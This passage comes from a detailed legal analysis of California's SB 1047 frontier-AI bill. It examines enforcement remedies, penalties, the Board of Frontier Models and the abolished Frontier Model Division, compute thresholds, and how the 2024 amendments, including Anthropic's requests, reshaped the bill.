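If a company began training a covered model in March 2026 without writing or publishing a protocol, and nothing went wrong, the state could not get either kind of damages. It could get the 10 per cent penalty only if the missing protocol were itself an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The Attorney General could argue that "imminent" describes only the risk, so any threat would qualify. A court would probably reject this reading because it would give "imminent" almost no effect. Even if the court accepted it, a missing document would be a weak example of a threat.

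An injunction would work well here because a court could order the company to write and publish the protocol, and perhaps to stop using the model until it had. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) lists suspension until a developer complies among the bill's penalties. The enrolled text does not include this remedy, though a court might have reached the same result through an injunction or the clause allowing "any other relief" it considered appropriate. Disobeying the order would be contempt. Fines for contempt are small in California, but a judge can jail a person who is able to comply but refuses, until they do.

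A company that had not published its protocol could have waited for the Attorney General to sue, published it the following week, and paid little more than legal fees.

The Attorney General would have had a harder time dealing with violations that were already over. For example, a developer might finish a three-month training run with weak security but no theft, or report an incident two weeks late without the delay causing any damage. An order can't undo either failure, and courts generally grant an injunction only if the defendant is likely to repeat the conduct.

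The state might also have sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break almost any other law. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and does not require injury. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also use it. SB 1047 expressly left other laws and remedies alone, so such a suit was probably allowed. The developer would have objected that the Legislature had just decided against penalties for harmless violations. The penalties would also have been small. Even if a court counted every day without a protocol as a separate violation, a year's penalties would total $912,500, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a $140 million training run.

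### How the August amendments turned the remedies around

| | April 16 | June 18 (committee amendments) | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a developer's penalty require harm or imminent risk? | No | No | Yes |
| What was the penalty a percentage of? | Development cost, excluding labour | Development cost, excluding labour | Market cost of training compute |
| Did an injunction require harm or imminent risk? | Yes | Yes | No |
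| Did the text name shutdown and deletion as remedies? | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the April text, by contrast, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty from the company with no protocol even though nobody was hurt. If the company had spent $140 million on the final run and another $160 million on data, equipment and experiments, the penalty could have been 10 per cent of the $300 million total, or $30 million. But the Attorney General could not have obtained an injunction ordering the company to write a protocol until there was harm or an imminent risk.

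According to the June summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the same condition applied to damages and shutdown orders. The summary also recorded Wiener's promise to restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The changes to penalties and injunctions followed in August.

The new basis for penalties was smaller and simpler to calculate. A developer would already have estimated the cost of its training compute to find out whether the model was covered, whereas "development cost" could have led to disputes over which failed experiments counted toward which model. But the penalty clause refers to prices "at the time of training" and, unlike the coverage test, does not mention the developer's own estimate, so a court could have chosen its own figure.

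Deletion was the harshest of the named remedies because it would destroy the product of a $140 million training run, while a company can restart a model after a shutdown. Calvin wrote that the final bill no longer "explicitly calls out" deletion or shutdown. A court could probably still have ordered either one if nothing milder would protect the public, but the Attorney General would have had to justify it without a provision that named it.

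Some accounts of these changes are misleading. Consumer Watchdog, which counts looser liability among the changes Anthropic recommended, wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only for injunctive relief and only after a catastrophic event. This is nearly the reverse of the enrolled text, in which an injunction is the main remedy available before such an event. Pillsbury gives the 10 and 30 per cent figures without the harm condition. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) stated the condition correctly and understood the change to reflect input from the technology industry. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described the amendments as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley.

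### Whether penalties should wait for harm

Calvin attributed the narrowing to stakeholders' fear of "premature enforcement". The fear had some basis, because the earlier text would have let the Attorney General seek tens of millions of dollars over a disagreement with a company about whether its tests were good enough, even if the model never hurt anyone. Such disagreements were likely because there were no settled methods for testing these models. Heavy penalties for every departure from a protocol would also have given developers more reason to promise little.

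The argument against the change is that the duties were meant to prevent disasters, but the penalties applied only once a disaster had happened or was imminent. The developer in the earlier example could spend $20 million on an extra month of testing. Skipping that month would save more than the $14 million maximum for a first penalty on a $140 million training run, and the developer would pay the penalty only if something went wrong and the state could trace it to the missing tests.

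Damages should make up the difference, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a firm worth $2 billion causes a $10 billion disaster, its owners lose at most $2 billion, so the other $8 billion gives them no financial reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for rare, enormous harms, which were the subject of SB 1047. Governments usually address it with penalties that don't depend on harm, such as speeding fines.

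The objection is most convincing for the simplest duties. It is usually easy to tell whether a company has published a protocol or hired an auditor, so a penalty for failing to do so would seldom be premature. A modest fixed fine for those failures, with the larger percentage-based penalties reserved for harm, would have addressed most of Calvin's concern. SB 53 takes roughly this approach, capping penalties at $1 million per violation without requiring harm.

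### Fines for cluster operators, auditors and employers

SB 1047 would have allowed fines against companies with smaller roles than developers, even if their violations caused no harm. The operator of a computing cluster would have faced up to $50,000 for a first violation of its customer-checking duties and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations. An operator could therefore have been fined for failing to record a customer's telephone number, while the customer that trained a covered model without a safety and security protocol could not have been penalized under the bill unless its violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

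The amounts were small next to the business involved. At $2 an hour, 10,000 H100s earn $50,000 in two and a half hours.

The same limits were meant to apply to auditors who misrepresented their findings or deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules. But the clause cites the wrong paragraph, and it sets the $50,000 limit for "a first violation of Section 22604", which covers computing clusters. Read literally, it gives no amount for an auditor's first offence, though a court would almost certainly have applied the $50,000 limit anyway.

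For retaliation against employees, the bill applied the Labor Code's penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, but only where the conduct would also violate the Labor Code. The Labor Code's protections against retaliation mainly cover people who report suspected illegality. A developer that fired an engineer for reporting a dangerous but lawful model would therefore have violated section 22607 but might have owed no penalty under this clause. The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction or damages.

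### Liability waivers and affiliated companies

The bill would have voided contract terms that waived liability for a violation, made that liability harder to enforce, or shifted it to a developer's customers. This would have included standard terms that users accept with a click.

The ban on shifting liability covered only deals made in exchange for access to a model. A developer could still have bought insurance, since insurers are paid in premiums rather than access, although California law does not allow insurance against punitive damages. It could also have agreed to share losses with a supplier or an outside testing company. A customer's agreement to arbitrate could not have bound the Attorney General, who never signed it. If a court had treated such an agreement as a burden on the customer's own claim, federal arbitration law would probably have overridden the bill.

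A separate rule concerned companies that use subsidiaries to avoid paying. Suppose a parent company gives its training work to a subsidiary that rents all its chips and keeps only $2 million in the bank. The subsidiary then owes a $42 million penalty. Normally the parent would not have to pay, because the law treats the two as separate companies. Under the bill, a court had to disregard that separation and make both liable for the full amount if it found two things:

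- the companies had arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, "purposely and unreasonably"
- because of those steps, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction

California courts can already disregard a company's separate identity when its owners abuse it, but they treat this as an exceptional step. The bill would have required courts to take it, "to the maximum extent allowed by law", once the state had proved both conditions. Pillsbury's summary omits the conditions, which makes the rule sound much broader. A parent that had created its subsidiary years earlier for tax reasons would not have met the first condition.

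### Private suits

The bill gave victims no express right to sue over a violation. California courts recognize an implied right to sue only where the Legislature clearly intended one, and the bill named only the Attorney General. The one clear exception was that employees could seek temporary relief after retaliation.

Victims, such as a hospital that lost $50 million in an attack, could still have sued for negligence. The Unfair Competition Law would have helped them less, because private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property, and they can recover only what the defendant took from them. A customer might have recovered its subscription fees, but the hospital could not have recovered its losses from the attack under that law.

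If the Attorney General had also won damages for the hospital's loss, the hospital could not have collected the same $50 million twice. The bill does not specify how a court should coordinate the two cases.

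## The Board of Frontier Models and the regulator it replaced

The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047, but the bill left the rules to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees departments that run the state's own purchasing, personnel and technology. Its rules would have needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Versions of the bill before August 2024 would instead have created a specialist regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with many more tasks.

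### What the division would have done

The April 16 version of the bill put the division in the Department of Technology, which mainly approves and oversees the state government's computing projects. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published a summary of its findings and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also have issued safety guidance, published anonymized incident reports and run an optional program to accredit auditors for three years at a time.

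The division could have charged developers fees, including one for each certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would have gone into a special fund that the division could have spent only with the Legislature's approval.

The division would also have helped the state prepare for AI emergencies. A California governor who proclaims a state of emergency gains wide temporary powers, such as taking over private property. The division would have described the kinds of AI event likely to justify a proclamation and the orders a governor could then give. A committee it appointed would have advised the governor on when to act. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, for example, the governor's staff would have had a list of options prepared in advance. None of this would have limited the governor's authority.

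A second committee, for open-source AI, would have written testing guidelines for harmless open models and considered incentives such as tax credits. The April text also would have required the division to set up confidential forums where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law. By June, the bill no longer included the forums.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also gave the division the power to change the compute thresholds and to accredit the auditors whose certificates were to become compulsory. Its staff pointed out that the division could then decide both who was subject to the bill and how strictly to enforce it. To make that power more accountable, they placed the division under a five-member board and moved it up one level, from the Department of Technology to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency.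 The July text, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, kept this arrangement.

### What remained after August

Calvin attributes the division's removal to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". He writes that its three most important responsibilities went to the agency. The Attorney General received some of the rest, and several tasks disappeared.

| Task | Before August | Enrolled bill |
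|---|---|---|
| Changing the compute thresholds | Division (from June) | Agency, with the board's approval |
| Safety guidance | Division | Agency, with the board's approval |
| Standards for auditors | Division, through accreditation and guidance | Agency, through binding rules that the board approves |
| Developers' annual filings | Division reviews them | Attorney General receives them |
| Incident reports | Division publishes them without names | Attorney General receives them |
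| Advice on emergencies | Division and a committee | Nobody |
| Advice on open-source AI | A committee | One seat on the board |
| Fees | Division charges developers | None |

In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the board as a new state agency that would have overseen the development of frontier models. That description better fits the division that the board replaced. The board could have approved or rejected the Government Operations Agency's rules and guidance, but the enrolled text gave it no power to inspect a developer, investigate an incident or stop a release.

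### The nine seats

From January 1, 2026, the governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. One seat was for someone from the open-source community and another for someone from the AI industry. The other three were for specialists in AI safety, in defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and in the four types of weapon covered by the definition of critical harm.

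The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the last two members, for whom the bill sets no qualifications. The governor could have appointed an executive officer to run the board, again with the Senate's confirmation.

The bill has no voting rule for the board. Under California's general rule for public bodies, a majority can act for the whole, so the governor's five appointees could have approved a regulation without anyone else's support. The governor also appoints the secretary of the Government Operations Agency, and so would have chosen both the person responsible for drafting the rules and most of the people who approved them.

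SB 1047 would have required board members to be free of direct and indirect outside influence and forbidden them to take instructions from anyone. But each member would have served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, for up to eight consecutive years. A governor could not have told an appointee how to vote, but could have replaced one after a vote the governor disliked.

Members also could not hold an incompatible job or have a financial interest in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board". The phrase was surely meant to cover developers and their auditors, although the board only approved the agency's rules and did not itself regulate anyone. This restriction would have made the industry seat hard to fill. An engineer at Google or OpenAI has a salary and usually shares, so the member would probably have come from a company too small to train a covered model, or have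 left a large one and sold the shares. The bill did not stop members from joining a developer immediately after leaving the board.

The bill does not define "financial interest" either. On the broadest reading, an academic whose pension fund held Microsoft shares could not have served on the board. California's general ethics law exempts diversified mutual funds from its rules on officials' investments, and a court would probably have applied the same exception to the board. A professor whose laboratory depended on a developer's research grant would have been a harder case.

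### Binding rules and guidance

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the agency would have had to issue two binding regulations, one on the compute thresholds and one on audits, and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm.

The audit rules had to protect the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. In writing them, the agency had to consider existing professional standards and the views of academics, companies, government bodies and the open-source community.

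Developers only had to "consider" the guidance, even though it could include more specific "requirements" under their duties. A developer that ran a smaller trial than the guidance recommended would not have broken the law if it had considered the recommendation first.

The annual audit would have given the guidance more force. An auditor would have had to check compliance with the whole of section 22603, including the duty to consider guidance, so a developer that had ignored a recommendation could have expected the published report to mention it. Most companies would probably have followed recommendations that were easy to follow, to avoid explaining themselves. But a developer that followed the guidance could still have been sued, because the bill did not make compliance with it a defence.

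Operators of computing clusters would have had a similar duty to consider federal guidance, but their list of sources leaves out the Government Operations Agency. This may have been an oversight. The list also covers "other reputable standard-setting organizations", which could include the agency.

### Changing the thresholds

The annual regulations would have updated two compute thresholds, 10^26 operations for new models and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned ones. The agency could have raised or lowered either one. Its changes would have had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. It would also have had to consider the compute used for models already identified as reasonably likely to cause a critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of interested groups.

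The committee's June version aimed the thresholds at models posing "the greatest risk" of critical harms, while the enrolled text refers to "significant risk". This change could have widened coverage as models improved. If ten developers had models that could help someone make a pathogen, the June wording would have supported covering only the two or three most dangerous models, and the final wording all ten.

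The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test for new models or the $10 million test for fine-tuning, which would have changed only with inflation or through the Legislature. This left it much freer to raise the compute threshold than to lower it. If it had decided in 2027 that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous, it could have lowered the threshold to that figure, which the European Union already uses. But a training run of that size costs $14 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilization, so the model would have stayed outside the bill because it fell short of the $100 million cost test.

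The table applies the same prices to other possible thresholds, ignoring inflation.

| New compute threshold | Cost of a run that size | Smallest run the bill would cover | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | About 7 × 10^25 | Cost |
| 5 × 10^25 | $70 million | About 7 × 10^25 | Cost |
| 10^26 (the original) | $140 million | 10^26 | Compute |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 10^27 | Compute |

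At these prices, reducing the compute threshold could have lowered the effective threshold by at most about 30 per cent. With computing as cheap as in the earlier GB200 example, a reduction would have had no effect, because the cost test would already have set the effective threshold. An increase could have exempted any number of models. For example, a threshold of 10^27 operations would have excluded Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

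The limits gave companies some certainty, since no official could have extended the bill to start-ups with $5 million training runs. But they also would have prevented the agency from extending it to a model trained with 10^25 operations that was capable of critical harm. The committee's staff expected an update to the definition to deal with such a model, but only the Legislature could have changed the cost test that excluded it.

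The agency would also have had to keep using compute as its measure, and could not have added a test of what a model can do or how people use it. In his veto message, Newsom rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The annual update was the bill's main way of taking new evidence into account, but it would have let the agency change only two compute thresholds.

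The bill does not specify how a change to the threshold for covered models would have affected existing models. If the threshold had been lowered, a model trained the year before could have become covered without having had a safety protocol. Its developer could not have met the pre-training duties retroactively, but would probably have owed audits and incident reports from then on.

SB 53 gives decisions about the law's scope back to the Legislature. The Department of Technology only advises lawmakers on changes, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

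### If the agency missed its deadline

If the agency had adopted no threshold regulation before January 1, 2027, the original figures would have stayed in effect until it did. Missing a later deadline would have had little effect, since a regulation normally stays in force until another replaces it.

The fallback still had a gap, because it depended on whether the agency had "adopted" a regulation, but a regulation could not take effect without the board's approval. If the agency had adopted new thresholds in December 2026 and the board had rejected them in January, the bill, read literally, would have had no compute threshold. A court would surely have kept the original figures, either by treating an unapproved regulation as not yet adopted or by relying on the bill's purpose.

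The bill provided no substitute for the audit rules or the guidance if they were never issued. Without them, auditors would have continued to rely on the statute and best practice, and developers would have had only other bodies' guidance to consider.

### The tie to federal guidance

The audit rules and the state's guidance would have had to be, "at a minimum", consistent with guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and its parent body, NIST. Companies were free to ignore that federal guidance, but it would have limited what the state regulator could issue.

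In June 2025, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its mission changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation and towards helping American companies innovate. The center kept the job of testing models for national security risks, including help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons. These risks are close to the harms SB 1047 addressed.

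The change would not by itself have forced California to relax its rules. "At a minimum" suggests a floor, so the state could have recommended four weeks of testing where the center recommended two. If the center had published nothing about audits, the state's audit rules could not have conflicted with its advice. But the state could not have directly contradicted advice the center did publish. If the center had advised developers never to let outsiders copy their most dangerous test questions, California could not have required auditors to take copies with them. The federal government could therefore have limited parts of the state's rules just by publishing advice.

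The threshold regulations did not have to be consistent with federal guidance. The agency had to consider federal compute thresholds, but President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the 10^26 figure, in January 2025.

### What a regulator would have cost

The enrolled bill included no cost estimate or funding for the agency's new work. Without the division's fees, the work would have depended on the state budget, and a shortage of money was an obvious reason the agency might have missed its deadlines.

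Estimates for later proposals give a rough idea of the costs. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated that the bill would cost the state Justice Department about $1.1 million at first and $2 million a year afterwards. The version it analyzed, like SB 1047, included audits and whistleblower protections. A dedicated regulator would cost far more. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover.

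The Frontier Model Division might have been smaller than that commission. But if it had cost $20 million a year, split equally among five developers, each would have paid $4 million, or about 3 per cent of the cost of a $140 million training run. The companies could have afforded that, but the division would still have been a lot of administration for five developers, especially in 2025, when it might have had only two or three covered models to review.

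### Was a dedicated regulator worth having?

A specialist regulator could have compared developers. If four companies had tested their models with the refusals removed and a fifth had not, staff who read every certification would have noticed. The Attorney General would have received the same information under the final bill, but his office had no duty to study it and no technical adviser to explain it. Lawyers who mostly handle fraud and consumer cases would have had to hire experts to judge whether a biological evaluation was sound.

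Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that a single party with a hold on the Legislature could control the division through its board, and so control California's whole AI industry. It called this "governance by politicians rather than governance by scientists" and preferred rules on how people use AI, or common evaluations for widely deployed models. The claim about the whole industry goes too far, because under the July text the division could not license models, most AI companies fell below the thresholds, and only courts could impose penalties. But politicians would have appointed every board member, and the division would have had real influence over a few large companies by setting thresholds and standards for auditors.

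The August amendments addressed the complaint about overhead but did little about this one. They removed the specialist staff and kept the political appointees. The seats reserved for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety gave the board more expertise, but its members could only vote on drafts written by an agency with no experience of regulating AI developers.

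## What the amendments removed

Amendments in 2024 removed several parts of SB 1047, including the Frontier Model Division. The table lists the ten amended versions. Its last column shows who wanted each change and draws on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) and on Calvin, because the bill texts don't include this information.

| Version | Main change to developers' duties | Who asked for it |
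|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Set out the main duties in nearly their April 8 form | Not stated |
| April 8 | Dropped the words "in 2024" from the 10^26-operation test, leaving it with no time limit | Not stated |
| April 16 | Renamed the "positive safety determination" the "limited duty exemption" | Not stated |
| April 30 and May 16 | By May 16, had made the exemption optional, narrowed "covered guidance" and let the Attorney General choose whether to sue | Not stated |
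| June 5 | Added the $100 million cost test and asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough for the exemption | Not stated |
| June 20 (the committee amendments of June 18) | Removed the exemption and covered guidance; made outside audits compulsory | Committee staff, partly in answer to the California Chamber of Commerce |
| July 3 | Replaced the auditor's pre-release certificate with an annual audit; extended the whistleblower rules to contractors | Wiener had agreed to expand whistleblower protections with the Assembly Judiciary Committee |
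| August 19 | Adopted reasonable care, limited penalties to harm or imminent risk, and required developers to publish their protocols | Companies, academics and open-source developers |
| August 22 | No visible change to developers' duties; apparently added rules for board members | Not stated |

### The limited duty exemption

Until June, the bill would have let a developer exempt a model from most of its requirements by deciding that the model was safe. The April 8 text required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for changes that other people might make to the model after training. No official had to approve the decision, but the developer had to certify the basis for it to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury.

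Before training, a developer could rely on a comparison with a known safe model, which was either a model the bill did not cover that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had an exemption. The planned model had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. On June 5 legislators removed those benchmarks from the bill's definition of a covered model, which left developers to compare "general capability", a term the bill did not define.

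The comparison made the exemption easier to claim for specialized models. A covered model that only forecast the weather would have had less general capability than a small chatbot, so its developer could have claimed the exemption before training. A company building the most capable language model yet could hardly have done so. It also could not have reached that level through a series of exempt models, because each had to be no more capable than the last.

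That developer would have had to meet all the pre-training duties and then test the finished model. If the tests showed that the model qualified, most of the duties would have ended. The developer would have had to send the division its methods and results within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after commercial, public or widespread use began.

A separate rule protected developers that claimed the exemption before training in good faith but wrongly. They had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until they met the full duties. Because the 30 days ran from the end of training, a company that finished on September 1 and discovered a dangerous ability on October 15 would have been too late to use the rule. The company could still have argued that its original decision was reasonable, because the bill withdrew protection only from unreasonable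 exemptions.

The committee's staff gave two reasons for striking the exemption. One was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which developers had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had decided whether the exemption applied. The complaint overstated the problem, because a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train the model by meeting the full duties, then test it and claim the exemption afterwards.

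The staff also argued that because the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the exemption could have spared safe models that crossed the threshold. Under the enrolled bill, the developer of the weather model would have needed a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and an annual audit. Still, the committee probably gave up little by removing the exemption, because most models trained at such expense are general-purpose. The removal also closed a large gap, since a company could have mistakenly judged a dangerous model exempt and told the state little more about it.

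### The ban on starting a training run

The bill's June 5 text required developers to "refrain from initiating training" of a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The April 8 text had the same rule, and neither version applied it to exempt models. The committee's June summary of the pre-training duties omits the ban, so the committee probably removed it then. Neither the staff's analysis nor Calvin's overview explains why.

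The ban would have been hard to apply. A developer would have had to predict the dangers of an untrained model from smaller models and from the compute it planned to use. The Attorney General would have had the same difficulty proving that the developer should never have started training.

Some dangers, such as the theft or escape of the weights, arise during training. The enrolled bill's ban on unreasonable risk excludes training, but before training, the developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks. In an extreme case, the Attorney General could have argued that a careful developer would not have begun the training run.

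The committee's staff also doubted that the word "refrain" prohibited anything. In discussing the parallel rule on releasing models, they cited a dictionary that defines the word as keeping oneself from following a passing impulse. On that reading, a developer only had to try its best. A court would probably have disagreed, because "shall refrain from" is an ordinary way to write a prohibition. The committee rewrote the release rule as an outright ban but apparently put nothing in place of the training rule.

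### Covered guidance

Before June, developers without an exemption had to "implement all covered guidance" before training. In the April 8 text this included:

- applicable guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division
- industry best practices, including the safety measures of companies with comparable models, and practices that experts in universities or non-profit organizations generally recognized
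- applicable safety standards from standard-setting organizations

By May 16 the list no longer included the outside experts or the standard-setting organizations. The remaining guidance also had to be relevant to managing the risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities.

Even the shorter list could have turned one company's choices into legal duties for its competitors. One developer might have five virologists test each model, while another trains its models only on offline computers. If both practices counted as covered guidance, a third developer would have had to adopt both, even if its own precautions worked better. Companies might also have disagreed about what was safe, and the bill did not explain how to follow conflicting practices.

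The committee's amendments required developers only to "consider" guidance. Anthropic (2024) objected even to that in a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, because state agencies had not yet written the guidance. It argued that the state might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. It wrote that its own leaders had spent months on the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. This is a good argument against making early guidance binding, but a weaker one against a duty only to consider it.

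### Uniform public prices

The enrolled bill omits section 22605, which legislators removed in August. That section would have required developers selling access to a covered model to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule, and operators of computing clusters to publish one for computing power. It would also have barred both from unlawful discrimination and "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or granting access. The purpose was probably to protect competition, since under the April 8 text the Frontier Model Division would also have monitored the markets for AI models.

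Prices could have varied with quality and quantity, so companies could still have offered published volume discounts. But customers buying the same service in the same quantity would have paid the same price. If a cloud company had charged $1.50 per H100-hour for 50,000 chips to a developer it partly owned, and $2 to everyone else, a competing developer that wanted 50,000 chips could have insisted on the lower price.

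Cluster operators could have given free or discounted computing to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers. Developers had no such exception, so a developer that gave a university a discount on a covered model would apparently have broken the rule.

Anthropic wrote that the section was unrelated to preventing catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. Calvin attributes its removal to feedback from start-ups and larger companies. The published prices would have helped in applying the safety duties, however, because the bill's cost test depended on the average market price of cloud computing, which is hard to establish when large customers negotiate in private.

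### Anthropic's requests and the August text

Anthropic, which would have been subject to the bill, sent a letter in July opposing it as it stood but promising support if the Legislature made all the changes the company requested. Anthropic wanted the law to deter catastrophes rather than enforce safety standards in advance. Under its proposal, developers would have had to publish a protocol and be honest about whether they followed it, but they would have chosen its contents. If a weakness in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would have shared liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

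Anthropic accepted that developers bear some responsibility for misuse. It argued in its letter that an AI developer can in principle train a model to avoid destructive behaviour, whereas a laptop manufacturer can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its product.

The letter lists six main changes and nine smaller ones. The table compares them with the August text.

| Anthropic's request | Result | What the August text did |
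|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only the duty to have and follow a protocol, honesty about it, and protection against imminent catastrophe | Partly adopted | Limited penalties to harm or imminent risk, but allowed injunctions over any duty |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted | Listed it among four factors |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Partly adopted | Abolished the division, but let the agency also lower the compute thresholds and write audit rules |
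| Remove the price schedules | Adopted | Deleted the section |
| Remove the customer checks by cluster operators | Refused | Kept them |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements about the protocol or failures to follow it | Refused | Protected reports of any violation of section 22603 and of dangerous models outside the bill |
| Expect less precise and reproducible descriptions of tests | Partly adopted | Moved the record of specific tests from before training to before use or release, but still required enough detail to replicate them |
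| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has done so | Adopted | Made an exception for reasonable evaluation |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Adopted | Removed the penalty of perjury |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm, and drop the catch-all category | Refused | Did neither |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing documents | Partly adopted | Required publication, but also filings with the Attorney General |
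| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly adopted | Let contractors rely on the developer's internal channel, but still banned them from retaliating |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted | Added a $10 million minimum to the compute threshold |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly adopted | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but did not mention secure storage |
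| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused | Kept the 72-hour limit |

By this count, the Legislature adopted four of the fifteen requests, partly adopted seven and refused four. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) similarly placed the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. It was still concerned mainly that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that poorly designed audits might miss the most important safety questions.

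One of Anthropic's requests would have made the bill stricter for some fine-tuners. At $2 per H100-hour, the bill's compute threshold meant that fine-tuning had to cost about $42 million before the result counted as a new model. For a model that cost $140 million to train, Anthropic's rule would have set the limit at $14 million, so more fine-tuners would have become developers. The rule would have been more lenient than the bill only for models that cost more than $420 million to train.

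Anthropic objected that the customer checks duplicated federal requirements, but the closest federal measure was a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal that concerned foreign customers and was not yet final.

Anthropic was responsible for only some of the changes the Legislature made in August. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quotes Wiener as saying he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Several of Anthropic's requests, including the one on price schedules, overlapped with other people's.

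### What changed on August 22

The final amendments seem to have been minor. The California Legislature's August 22 text shows some deleted wording beside its replacement, and the only visible deletion is in the numbering of the board's nine seats. Legislators probably renumbered the list because they were adding the rules that follow it, on members' independence and their eight-year limit on service. They could also have inserted words elsewhere that the text doesn't mark.

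The changes that started audits earlier and extended the release ban to internal use both replaced older wording, so they probably date from August 19. The enrolled text of September 3 appears to contain no further substantive changes.

### Was the bill watered down?

Under the April 8 text, a company planning to train a language model that might help someone build a weapon could not have started training while an unreasonable risk remained. It would have had to follow all covered guidance and choose its tests in advance, and a violation could have led to a penalty even if nobody was hurt. Under the enrolled bill, the company could have started training despite such a risk and settled the specific tests later. It would only have had to consider the guidance, and it would have risked a penalty only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

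For the company with the weather model, the bill became stricter. In April, the company could have claimed an exemption and would have had few duties beyond reports of certain incidents, periodic reviews and a public price list. By September, it would have had to meet every duty of a frontier developer.

Other amendments also made the bill stricter. They required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, extended the ban on unreasonable risk to models that never left the company, and let the Attorney General seek an injunction without showing harm. The June 5 text had also barred damages for violations before July 2025, as well as deletion orders and most shutdown orders for violations before 2026. The enrolled bill kept only the delay for penalties.

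Most of the new duties came from the June committee amendments and the less publicized parts of the August ones. The best-known August changes reduced the state's power to punish violations before any harm occurred, so "watered down" describes the bill's enforcement better than its duties. However, removing the training ban and binding guidance did weaken the requirements developers had to meet before training.

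The amendments did not win over all the bill's critics. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility and clarity in an August 19 letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". In its August letter, Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters for the strength of the opposition, because they had recognized the need to avoid unnecessary burdens only "very late in the process". The price schedules support that criticism, since they did little for safety but stayed in the bill until August.
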